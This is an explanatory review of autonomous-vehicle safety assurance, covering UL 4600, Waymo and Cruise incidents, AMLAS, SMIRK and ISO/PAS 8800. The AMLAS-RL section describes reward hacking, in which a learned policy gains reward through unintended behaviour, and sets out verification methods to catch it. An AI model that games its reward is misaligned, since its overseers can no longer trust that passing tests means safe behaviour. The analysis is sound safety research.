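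UL 4600 grew out of an Underwriters Laboratories (UL) event in April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash. The head of the safety firm Edge Case Research gave a talk there on self-driving cars. A panel of 31 experts from developers, insurers, universities, consumer groups and government approved the first edition, published in April 2020. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition, which added self-driving trucks. That edition is 291 pages long, and the American National Standards Institute's shop still listed it as the most recent in 2026.

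The standard gives no credit for a human who drives, supervises or remotely controls the vehicle, according to its published scope (UL, 2023). Another standard would therefore have to address whether Uber's operator in Tempe could have done her job properly.

### Prompts and exclusions

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements", which are points for the safety case to address. They range from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. The prompts come in four grades:

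- Mandatory: the safety case must address the point.
- Required: it must address the point unless the point cannot apply, as with a prompt about a sensor the car doesn't have.
- Highly recommended: the developer may leave it out but has to record a reason.
- Recommended: the developer may leave it out freely.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) also lists "pitfalls", which are prompts about known mistakes.

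A developer can deal with a difficult prompt by excluding the situation from the operational design domain, but must then argue that the exclusion is safe. In UL's example, a robotaxi does not operate in snow. Unforecast snow may still fall during a trip, so the developer has to show that the car can stop safely in its lane, and that such stops will be rare enough for the extra risk to be acceptable. Another example excludes unpaved roads without lane markings. Maps and geofences keep the car away from them, but the developer must also argue that the car will quickly identify ordinary roads that have temporarily lost their markings because of repaving.

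UL 4600 does not cover how much risk is acceptable, or other legal and ethical questions. It defines "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk, and the safety case defines what is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this lets whoever writes the safety case decide what "safe" means. The standard has no numerical limits like the FAA's, but it highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle. This would avoid the mistake that Putze and colleagues found in ISO 21448's worked example, where each of ten hazards could use up the entire risk allowance.

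An assessor then checks the safety case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor, says that the assessor must be independent but may work for the developer, and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The development team judges the technical substance. The developer doesn't have to publish the safety case and receives no certificate. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Tech that when the assessor signs off, only the people in the room know.

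### From a claim about pedestrians to an indicator

UL 4600 treats machine learning as one part of the safety argument for the whole vehicle. Developers must consider whether training data, test data and field reports are inaccurate, incomplete or biased. The standard has separate groups of claims on sensing, perception and machine learning, and *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes one of these groups from the draft that the panel voted on. A developer who claims that perception works acceptably must report at least how often it misses real objects (false negatives) and detects objects that aren't there (false positives), but can choose which test to use.

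For a robotaxi that carries passengers at night, the argument might run as follows:

1. The robotaxi's overall risk is acceptable in its operational design domain.
2. It avoids hitting pedestrians on city streets at night.
3. Its perception detects pedestrians early enough for the car to stop.
4. The neural network behind that perception suits the task, and its training and test images represent those streets.
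5. In tests, the car met 30,000 pedestrians at night and detected none of them too late.

The last line is evidence and the others are claims. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as for ISO 21448. If the safety case allows one late or missed detection per 10,000 encounters, about 30,000 independent encounters with no late or missed detections support the claim with 95% confidence. False positives would need a separate limit.

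The fourth claim takes the most work to support, and UL 4600 supplies no ready-made argument for it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) offers one for a learned sensor. The argument covers the choice of algorithm, the extent and quality of the data, and trials in simulation and on the road. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, goes further for a single learned component.

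Evidence of this kind is gathered before launch, and streets change afterwards. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, which are measured values with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If a value crosses its threshold, the claim is false and someone has to respond. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, wrote that indicators should show whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether data from the field look as expected.

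In the example, the car could record a late detection whenever it first detected a pedestrian inside its stopping distance, although nothing had been hiding them. If the fleet met 5,000 pedestrians a week at night, the allowed rate would mean about one late detection every two weeks, so the developer might set the threshold at four in one week.

| True rate of late detections | Expected per week | Chance of four or more in a week |
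|---|---|---|
| As allowed, 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Twice as high | 1 | 2% |
| Ten times as high | 5 | 73% |

This indicator would probably detect a tenfold increase in the rate within a week or two, and it would raise a false alarm only about once in 11 years. It would take about a year on average to detect a doubling. The developer could catch smaller changes by counting over longer periods, but pedestrians would be exposed to the fault in the meantime.

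Late detections are a leading indicator because they can give warning before anyone is hurt, while a count of pedestrians struck would be a lagging one. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also has developers review their indicators when they update the software, which matters for a learned component because retraining can change how it responds to any image.

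A claim can be false even when its indicator stays within its threshold. If the network never detects a pedestrian, the car records no late detection unless a different sensor notices the person. Ratiu and colleagues list 11 ways the approach can fail, including that the response may come too late or may not work. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves. For instance, a crash without warning from any leading indicator is a sign that the set of indicators is incomplete. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer can slow the cars down, keep them out of certain areas, retrain the network or, in an extreme case, take the whole fleet off the road.

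### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In a 2011 paper on their use in certification, she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other methods of regulation.

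The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the document was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The defence company QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, had supported the safety case without checking it properly.

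Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having people who knew the aircraft write them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" to change the writers' attitude. Others have tried to build Leveson's criticism into the method. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* has writers search for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence looks good. In the pedestrian example, one defeater would be that most of the 30,000 encounters took place at a few well-lit crossings. The pitfall prompts in UL 4600 serve a similar purpose.

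These replies help, but a careless author can fill in a list of defeaters as mechanically as any other form. The independent assessor is also a weak safeguard, given what happened with the Nimrod and that UL 4600 allows the assessor to be an employee who mainly checks completeness. Performance indicators seem the best reply, because data from the road can show that a claim in the safety case is wrong even if nobody was looking for doubts. The indicators' value still depends on who picks the thresholds and what the company does when a number is bad.

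The usual definition of a safety case, which UL 4600 borrows from a British defence standard, refers to a system that is safe in "a given environment". In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) asks whether that definition is broken, since a self-driving car's environment keeps changing and nobody can define it completely.

### Which companies follow it

The standard comes with no certificate and no duty to publish, so outsiders have little way of knowing who conforms to it. In 2020, Fratrik and Nneji listed supporters including Argo AI, Aurora, Baidu, Intel, Nissan and Uber's self-driving unit. Supporting a standard is a much weaker commitment than following it. Argo AI and Uber's unit no longer exist. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, has named UL 4600 as one of the standards behind its safety case.

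Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has committed less to UL 4600 and uses its own method to decide whether its cars are ready. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes UL 4600 as a "suggested standard". Robotaxi crash records can therefore show how well safety arguments in general hold up on the road, but they are not evidence for or against UL 4600.

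### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In April 2023 it reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

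Cruise had the engineering consultancy Exponent investigate the technical causes. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and had lost track of the woman, although her legs were visible on a camera. Pulling out of traffic is often the safer choice after a minor side impact, but the car did so before the software had established where the woman was. This was the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers, in which nothing has broken. A safety case would have needed a claim that the car never moves off after a collision until it has confirmed that nobody is underneath.

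Cruise's conduct after the crash did the company at least as much damage. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after it. In those meetings, staff played the video, or tried to over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators.

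California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report on the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

A performance indicator is no use if the staff who see it keep bad news from the people who should act on it. UL 4600 covers safety culture, but according to Ratiu and colleagues it only "highly recommends" that companies measure that culture. None of the investigations assessed Cruise against the standard, so it is not known whether following it would have prevented the dragging or the false report.

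### Waymo's safety case

Waymo set out its approach to safety cases in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The top-level claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk, the same phrase ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 use. Waymo's engineers sort hazards into three layers: architectural (the vehicle's hardware and software), behavioural (how it drives) and operational (how the service is run, such as remote assistance). They set acceptance criteria for these hazards and test each new software release against those criteria before it carries passengers. A separate review examines whether the argument and evidence are credible.

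One of the tests compares the software in simulation with a model of a sober, attentive human driver. That is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. In another study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

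After release, the crash record is a check on the safety case. Waymo says the record does not establish whether its cars are safe enough, and leaves that question to the safety case. But it has published its method, not the full argument and evidence, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the crash record.

### 271 million miles against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's own researchers compare the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. They have published their method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in a paper covering the first 56.7 million miles, and have since updated the figures on the company's website.

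The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that US law requires the company to file. For human drivers, the researchers use police records and annual mileage from the same counties. They count only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They count every crash in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
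|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals as error bars. The counts and intervals in the table follow from its published differences if the much larger human sample is treated as exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on only three events, but even its lower end is a large reduction.

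The results vary by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. It had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The improvement was smallest in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169. These crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, presumably because a robotaxi can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. For head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, Waymo found no statistically significant difference.

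Several choices in the benchmark could make Waymo look safer than it is. The researchers raise the human figure for injuries because they assume that 32% go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims over 25 million miles with claims for recent car models only, and found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo. The researchers could not adjust for the time of day with the mileage data they had, although crash rates are higher late at night.

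The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, has made its own comparison. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers went through the reports and kept only the crashes that someone would probably have reported to the police, which left 64. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The result is smaller, but it covers minor crashes as well, and it supports the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do on the same streets. (Waymo quotes an IIHS officer on its website under the heading of research partners, so the two are not strangers.)

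Deaths are still too rare for a separate comparison. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers might have caused about three over Waymo's whole distance, and even zero deaths would prove little. The totals also combine every version of the software since the driverless service began, so a new release could be worse than the last one without changing the average much.

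### The recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo's recalls give a less favorable picture. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, and fix it. For a robotaxi, the fix is usually new software or a restriction on where the car may go.

| Date | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers |
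| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving past stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into standing water |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering closed construction zones on freeways |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes, and not staying stopped for police hand signals |

The recall filing on school buses, which NHTSA published, covers software from 20 August 2025 up to a release on 5 November. The dates suggest that an update introduced the fault to the whole fleet at once.

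Waymo's problem with freeway work zones took longer to emerge. In April 2026 its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events the next day, according to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*. On 18 May seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix and reported the defect to NHTSA on 12 June.

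In the autumn, three more Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department said that cars had kept entering construction zones despite Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit at the Highway 101 site. The company stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Within days it issued two recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same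 Day*).

A closed lane is like UL 4600's example of a road under repaving, because the developer has to exclude it from the operational design domain and show that the car will recognise it. Waymo's cars evidently could not recognise closed lanes reliably. The crash comparison does not capture these failures, because it leaves out freeways and because driving into a closed lane usually ends without a crash. It covers injuries on ordinary streets, where the evidence for Waymo is strong. It would include, for example, the child whom a Waymo car struck near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car, and Waymo told NHTSA that the injuries were minor.

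Leading indicators are meant to track incidents that don't end in a crash, and Waymo did notice the early ones and respond. Its fixes have been less convincing. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the school bus recall had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo had said that all its cars had the corrected software by 17 November 2025, but most of the recorded incidents happened after that date.

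## AMLAS: building the safety argument for one learned component

UL 4600 requires developers to argue that a learned component suits its task, but leaves them to construct the argument. In February 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a method for doing so, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, each with a template for one part of the argument. The method starts from the safety requirements of the whole car and covers a single component, such as the network that finds pedestrians. It mainly addresses supervised learning in which training finishes before the component enters service.

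### The York programme and who uses its method

AMLAS came out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which ran from 2018 to 2023. Before the programme began, the University of York announced £10 million from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, and £2 million of its own. The programme aimed to do basic research on the safety of robots and autonomous systems and turn it into free guidance for developers and regulators. It also funded 26 demonstrator projects and trained more than 1,000 people, according to the university's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. In spring 2024 the foundation and the university launched its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy.

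York has published companion methods that cover what AMLAS leaves out. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes SACE, which covers a whole autonomous system in its surroundings. The BIG Argument combines the technical safety case with questions about an AI system's effects on people and society.

Silicon Republic named NHS Digital, the British Standards Institution and the consultancy Human Factors Everywhere as early users of AMLAS. People from NHS Digital and Human Factors Everywhere had already reviewed the draft. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists three published applications: a satellite that detects wildfires, software that advises doctors on treating sepsis, and a Swedish emergency braking system called SMIRK. The satellite mission and SMIRK were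 both simulations, so they provide little evidence of how AMLAS would work on a commercial product.

### Six stages

Safety engineers work through the stages while the developers build the component, and a bad result at one stage can send everyone back to an earlier one.

| Stage | Input | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it | The allocated requirements, plus everything from the later stages |
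| 2. Safety requirements | The allocated requirements | Measurable requirements for the model preserve their intent, and the model meets them | Expert reviews or simulations |
| 3. Data | The model's safety requirements | The data are good enough to train and test the model | Data requirements and their justification, a log of how the team made the data, and validation results |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements, development data and internal test data | The developers built the model in a suitable way | A log of design decisions and the internal test results |
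| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and separate verification data | The model meets each requirement on data its developers never saw | Test results or mathematical proofs, and a log showing independence |
| 6. Deployment | The model, the system's requirements and a set of operating scenarios | The component still meets its requirements inside the system and in use | Integration tests and a log of expected errors |

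Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the first two stages with a pedestrian detector. The stage 1 requirement is that the component identifies pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing. The same wording could apply to a component built with any technology. If another sensor also covers the crossing, the engineers can set a less demanding requirement for the network.

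Stage 2 turns the requirement into something a tester can measure. The network must detect people with at least 93% accuracy and place them within five pixels of their true position, in all expected lighting conditions and whatever their pose. An overall accuracy score would not be enough, because some errors are more dangerous than others. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph.

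In stage 3, engineers write requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. To check completeness, they list the ways conditions can vary and look for gaps in the data. For a system that reads road signs, 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. Few data sets will contain them all, so the engineers have to explain why the missing ones don't matter. The guidance gives an example of poor balance, a model for predicting kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men.

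The team divides the data into three sets. Developers use one to train the model and another for their own tests. A separate group collects the third set, the verification data, and tries to find realistic ways to make the model fail. This partly answers Leveson's complaint that people who write safety cases look only for evidence that the system is safe. The group hides its data from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass on those images.

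Stage 5 requires at least one check for each safety requirement. Mathematical proof is an option, but the property proved may be of little use. For example, a proof that the network gives the same answer when each pixel changes by less than 0.06 doesn't show how well the network works in rain.

In stage 6, the system has to tolerate the errors that remain. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a car with an 80% accurate detector could use the majority result from several successive images. With five images and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But if the detector is always either right on all five images or wrong on all five, accuracy stays at 80%. A safety case that relies on such voting therefore needs evidence of how errors cluster across successive images.

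### The argument as a diagram

AMLAS uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing safety arguments. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how narrower claims support it, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Lines connect these from the top claim down to the evidence, with context, assumptions and justifications drawn to the side. Each type of element has its own shape.

The example below shortens and renumbers part of the safety argument for SMIRK. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives the full argument. Indentation replaces the lines.

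- Goal 1: the pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements.
  - Context: a rural road in clear daylight.
  - Strategy: argue from tests on data that the developers never saw.
    - Justification: mathematical proof is not mature enough for a network this complex.
    - Goal 2: the testers worked independently of the developers.
      - Solution: the verification log.
    - Goal 3: the results meet every requirement.
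      - Solution: the test results.
    - Goal 4: the test images are sufficient for that road.
      - Solution: the verification log.

Laying the argument out like this makes it easier to see where its support is weak. Measurements support goal 3, while goal 4 depends on a document in which the testers justify their own choice of images. The notation can't show whether either goal is true. It also lets an author state an assumption without supporting it, as AMLAS does with the requirements it receives from the rest of the car.

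### SMIRK: an emergency brake with a published safety case

RISE Research Institutes of Sweden built SMIRK with industrial partners in a two-year project and released the code, the data and the safety case. According to Borg and colleagues, the project was the first complete application of AMLAS by anyone other than its inventors. The safety case has 34 parts, even though the team kept the task small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a straightforward country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

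SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and software calculates the time to a collision. If it is under four seconds, the next step begins.
2. A neural network called YOLOv5 searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. Simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
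5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes with full force.

The top requirement is that the car brakes if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. Workshop participants identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else ("ghost braking"). The limit on false detections is much stricter than the limit on misses, presumably because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can do nothing about sudden braking.

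All the images came from a commercial driving simulator. The team wrote scripts in which eight human figures each walked or ran across or along the road in 616 ways, and five geometric shapes, such as cones and cubes, crossed it in 20 ways. The training data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, plus a cylinder. The verification data contained a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. Its 208,884 images show only three people on 1,848 scripted walks and runs. Successive images of the same scene are not independent, as Patel and Jung found with lidar, so these images provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

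The network in step 3 is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It learns to do this well for images like those in its training data, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests the original is unlike that data. The autoencoder couldn't reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away.

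An independent team tested the component on the verification data.

| Measure | Limit applied | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

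Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets every requirement, but the last row is doubtful. The requirement is that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail, but the results use a limit of 3%. With the autoencoder, 2.3% failed, which meets the 3% limit but not the required 1%.

SMIRK passed overall, but the autoencoder made it miss many more pedestrians. Within 80 metres, the autoencoder cut false detections from 330 to 23, and SMIRK would have failed the requirement on false detections without it. But it raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 extra misses happened within 50 metres, where the car has least time to stop. Of these extra misses, 2,546, or 92%, were images of the construction worker, probably because his clothes differed from the casual and business dress in the network's training data. SMIRK also treats any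 object it has rejected once as an anomaly from then on, so one false rejection can stop the car from braking for that person at all.

Full-system tests in the simulator went better. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a geometric shape. In one of the two collisions, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them.

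Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They have not worked out how much of the safety case would apply to one, and they expect the work on data and deployment to change most. The simulated road has almost no natural variety, so it contains hardly anything that the detector might mistake for a person. Every pedestrian also has the same radar signature. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. The team accepts that this weakens the study.

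### AMLAS-RL: learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and learns a rule, called a policy, for choosing actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. Engineers therefore have no fixed set of labelled images to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this case in a version called AMLAS-RL. In stage 3, engineers write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of collecting three data sets. They judge the simulator in which the system learns by the same four qualities that AMLAS applies to data. For example, its physics must be accurate, and its situations must cover those the system will meet.

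The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle with two independently driven wheels. It has to reach a destination past one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all in random positions, and it has energy for 250 time steps. The safety requirements are that the vehicle:

- reaches the destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions;
- spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones;
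- hits the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

The developers reward the vehicle for getting closer to its destination. They intend to deduct 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. This reward doesn't fully express the requirements because it leaves out the 20-step limit. The vehicle can earn more by staying in a zone beyond that limit if doing so brings it closer to the destination quickly enough. Under AMLAS-RL, engineers therefore test the requirements directly and use the reward mainly to check whether learning is working.

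| Measure | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle | Calculated from a simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination in time | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle appeared to pass until the verifiers started it close to the obstacle. It then missed its targets for reaching the destination and staying out of unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should return to stage 3, so their account of deployment is hypothetical. The verifiers' finding is a good argument for having a separate group look for failures.

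The evidence for the earlier passes is weaker than it looks. The vehicle succeeded in 602 of the 1,000 trials, but about 626 successes would have been needed to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 60% of the time. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the results give an average of 15.5 steps, and many missions could have gone over 20 steps without raising the average above that.

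Two apparent misprints show how easy it is to misstate a goal in writing. As printed, the reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so collisions would increase the vehicle's reward. The formal requirements also swap the codes for reaching the destination and hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the code implemented both correctly.

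Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. Imrie and colleagues address it in three stages. In stage 4, developers record the reward function, and if the system exploits it, they ask whether the safety requirements were too vague to guide the function's design. In stage 5, verifiers use measures other than the reward and look for scenarios that might expose reward hacking. In stage 6, engineers log whole sequences of behaviour, because each action may look harmless alone. Their example is a vehicle that learns to always drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load.

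None of the three safety requirements forbids driving in reverse, so a vehicle that reversed could pass every test in stage 5. Someone would have to notice the reversing in stage 6 and recognise it as a problem. AMLAS-RL has a sensible routine for catching a reward that departs from the requirements, but no systematic way to find something that both the reward and the requirements leave out.

The paper cites alignment research on this problem only once, for the definition of reward hacking, which comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022). The original AMLAS guidance similarly cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early alignment paper, when it warns that relying on a single measure can produce a system that passes its tests but still behaves in unintended ways.

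### Requirements and data taken on trust

An AMLAS argument can be complete and still support an unsafe component if it starts from the wrong requirements. The template for stage 1 includes an explicit assumption that the requirements allocated to the component are correct. Hawkins and colleagues say the safety case for the whole system should justify this assumption with a full argument and evidence. They also have engineers report new failure modes back to the system's safety analysis. But they acknowledge a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they specify, and accept that it is very hard to write even a credible set of requirements for an open environment.

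The division of labour is reasonable, since the people training a pedestrian detector can't decide alone how many missed pedestrians a car may tolerate. SMIRK shows how the link between the two sides can fail. Its 93% accuracy requirement came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, which drew on an earlier study of pedestrian crossings. Borg and colleagues checked that the figure was feasible and that the system worked in simulation, but they did not derive it from a tolerable rate of harm, whereas the worked example in ISO 21448 does this for unwanted braking. The figure also doesn't distinguish a detector that misses each pedestrian in 7% of the images from one that never detects 7% of pedestrians, which is far more dangerous. SMIRK's requirement on sequences of five images, the one with two different limits, would help to tell these apart.

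The claim about data has a similar weakness. Hawkins and colleagues say only that the data must make a safe model possible, not that good data guarantee one. Where engineers use simulated images, they must identify how the simulation differs from the real world and show that the differences don't matter for safety. They must also show that each of the three data sets meets the data requirements. SMIRK's requirements call for every type of pedestrian expected on the road, but its training set has only three of the eight pedestrian figures, and no child or construction worker. The team left the others out so that it could test the model on figures it hadn't seen in training. With only eight figures, the team couldn't train the model on every type of pedestrian and still have unfamiliar ones for testing.

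The remaining safeguard is to monitor the component in use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and having little supporting software. York has released a prototype tool for Microsoft Visio, and stage 6 does require monitoring of inputs, outputs and assumptions. But the criticism is partly right, because the 2021 guidance refers readers elsewhere for how to argue that a component stays safe in operation. Monitoring also works best for assumptions that someone has written down. A car can measure the light and hand control back to the driver at dusk, but SMIRK's engineers could have checked for work clothes only if they had thought of them first.

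## ISO/PAS 8800: extending car safety standards to AI

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the car industry's own document on learned components, whereas AMLAS is guidance from a university. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to any AI that affects the safety of a series-production vehicle other than a moped. Its scope is wider than that of ISO 21448, which deals with functions that depend on sensing the surroundings. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

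### A six-year specification and its replacement

"PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a format that ISO uses when an industry needs a document quickly. Within six years, ISO must either convert a PAS into a full International Standard or withdraw it. ISO registered this project in September 2021 and published the 172-page document on 13 December 2024, so it has until December 2030 to decide. UL (2025) reports that experts from companies and universities in 17 countries wrote it. According to AcademicJobs, the safety researcher Simon Burton led the work. A paper he wrote in 2022 sets out similar reasoning.

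ISO is already preparing a replacement for the 2024 text, which carmakers will have until the new standard appears. It marked the text for revision in February 2026 and dropped a plan for a new PAS in two parts. On 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a full standard instead. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the vocabulary, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for every kind of AI. Later parts can add detail on particular methods. In June 2026 the working group also began two companion technical reports, which will inform readers but set no requirements: DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026).

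### How it divides the work with the older standards

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues at RISE, the institute that built SMIRK, applied ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how the specification distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. An AI model is the part, such as a trained network with its weights, that draws conclusions from an input. An AI system contains one or more models and any software that prepares their inputs or processes their outputs.

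ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model and the AI system as a whole. ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function and all ordinary software, including any inside the AI system. If a program crops the camera image before the pedestrian detector receives it, engineers develop that program under ISO 26262 and the detector's neural network under ISO/PAS 8800.

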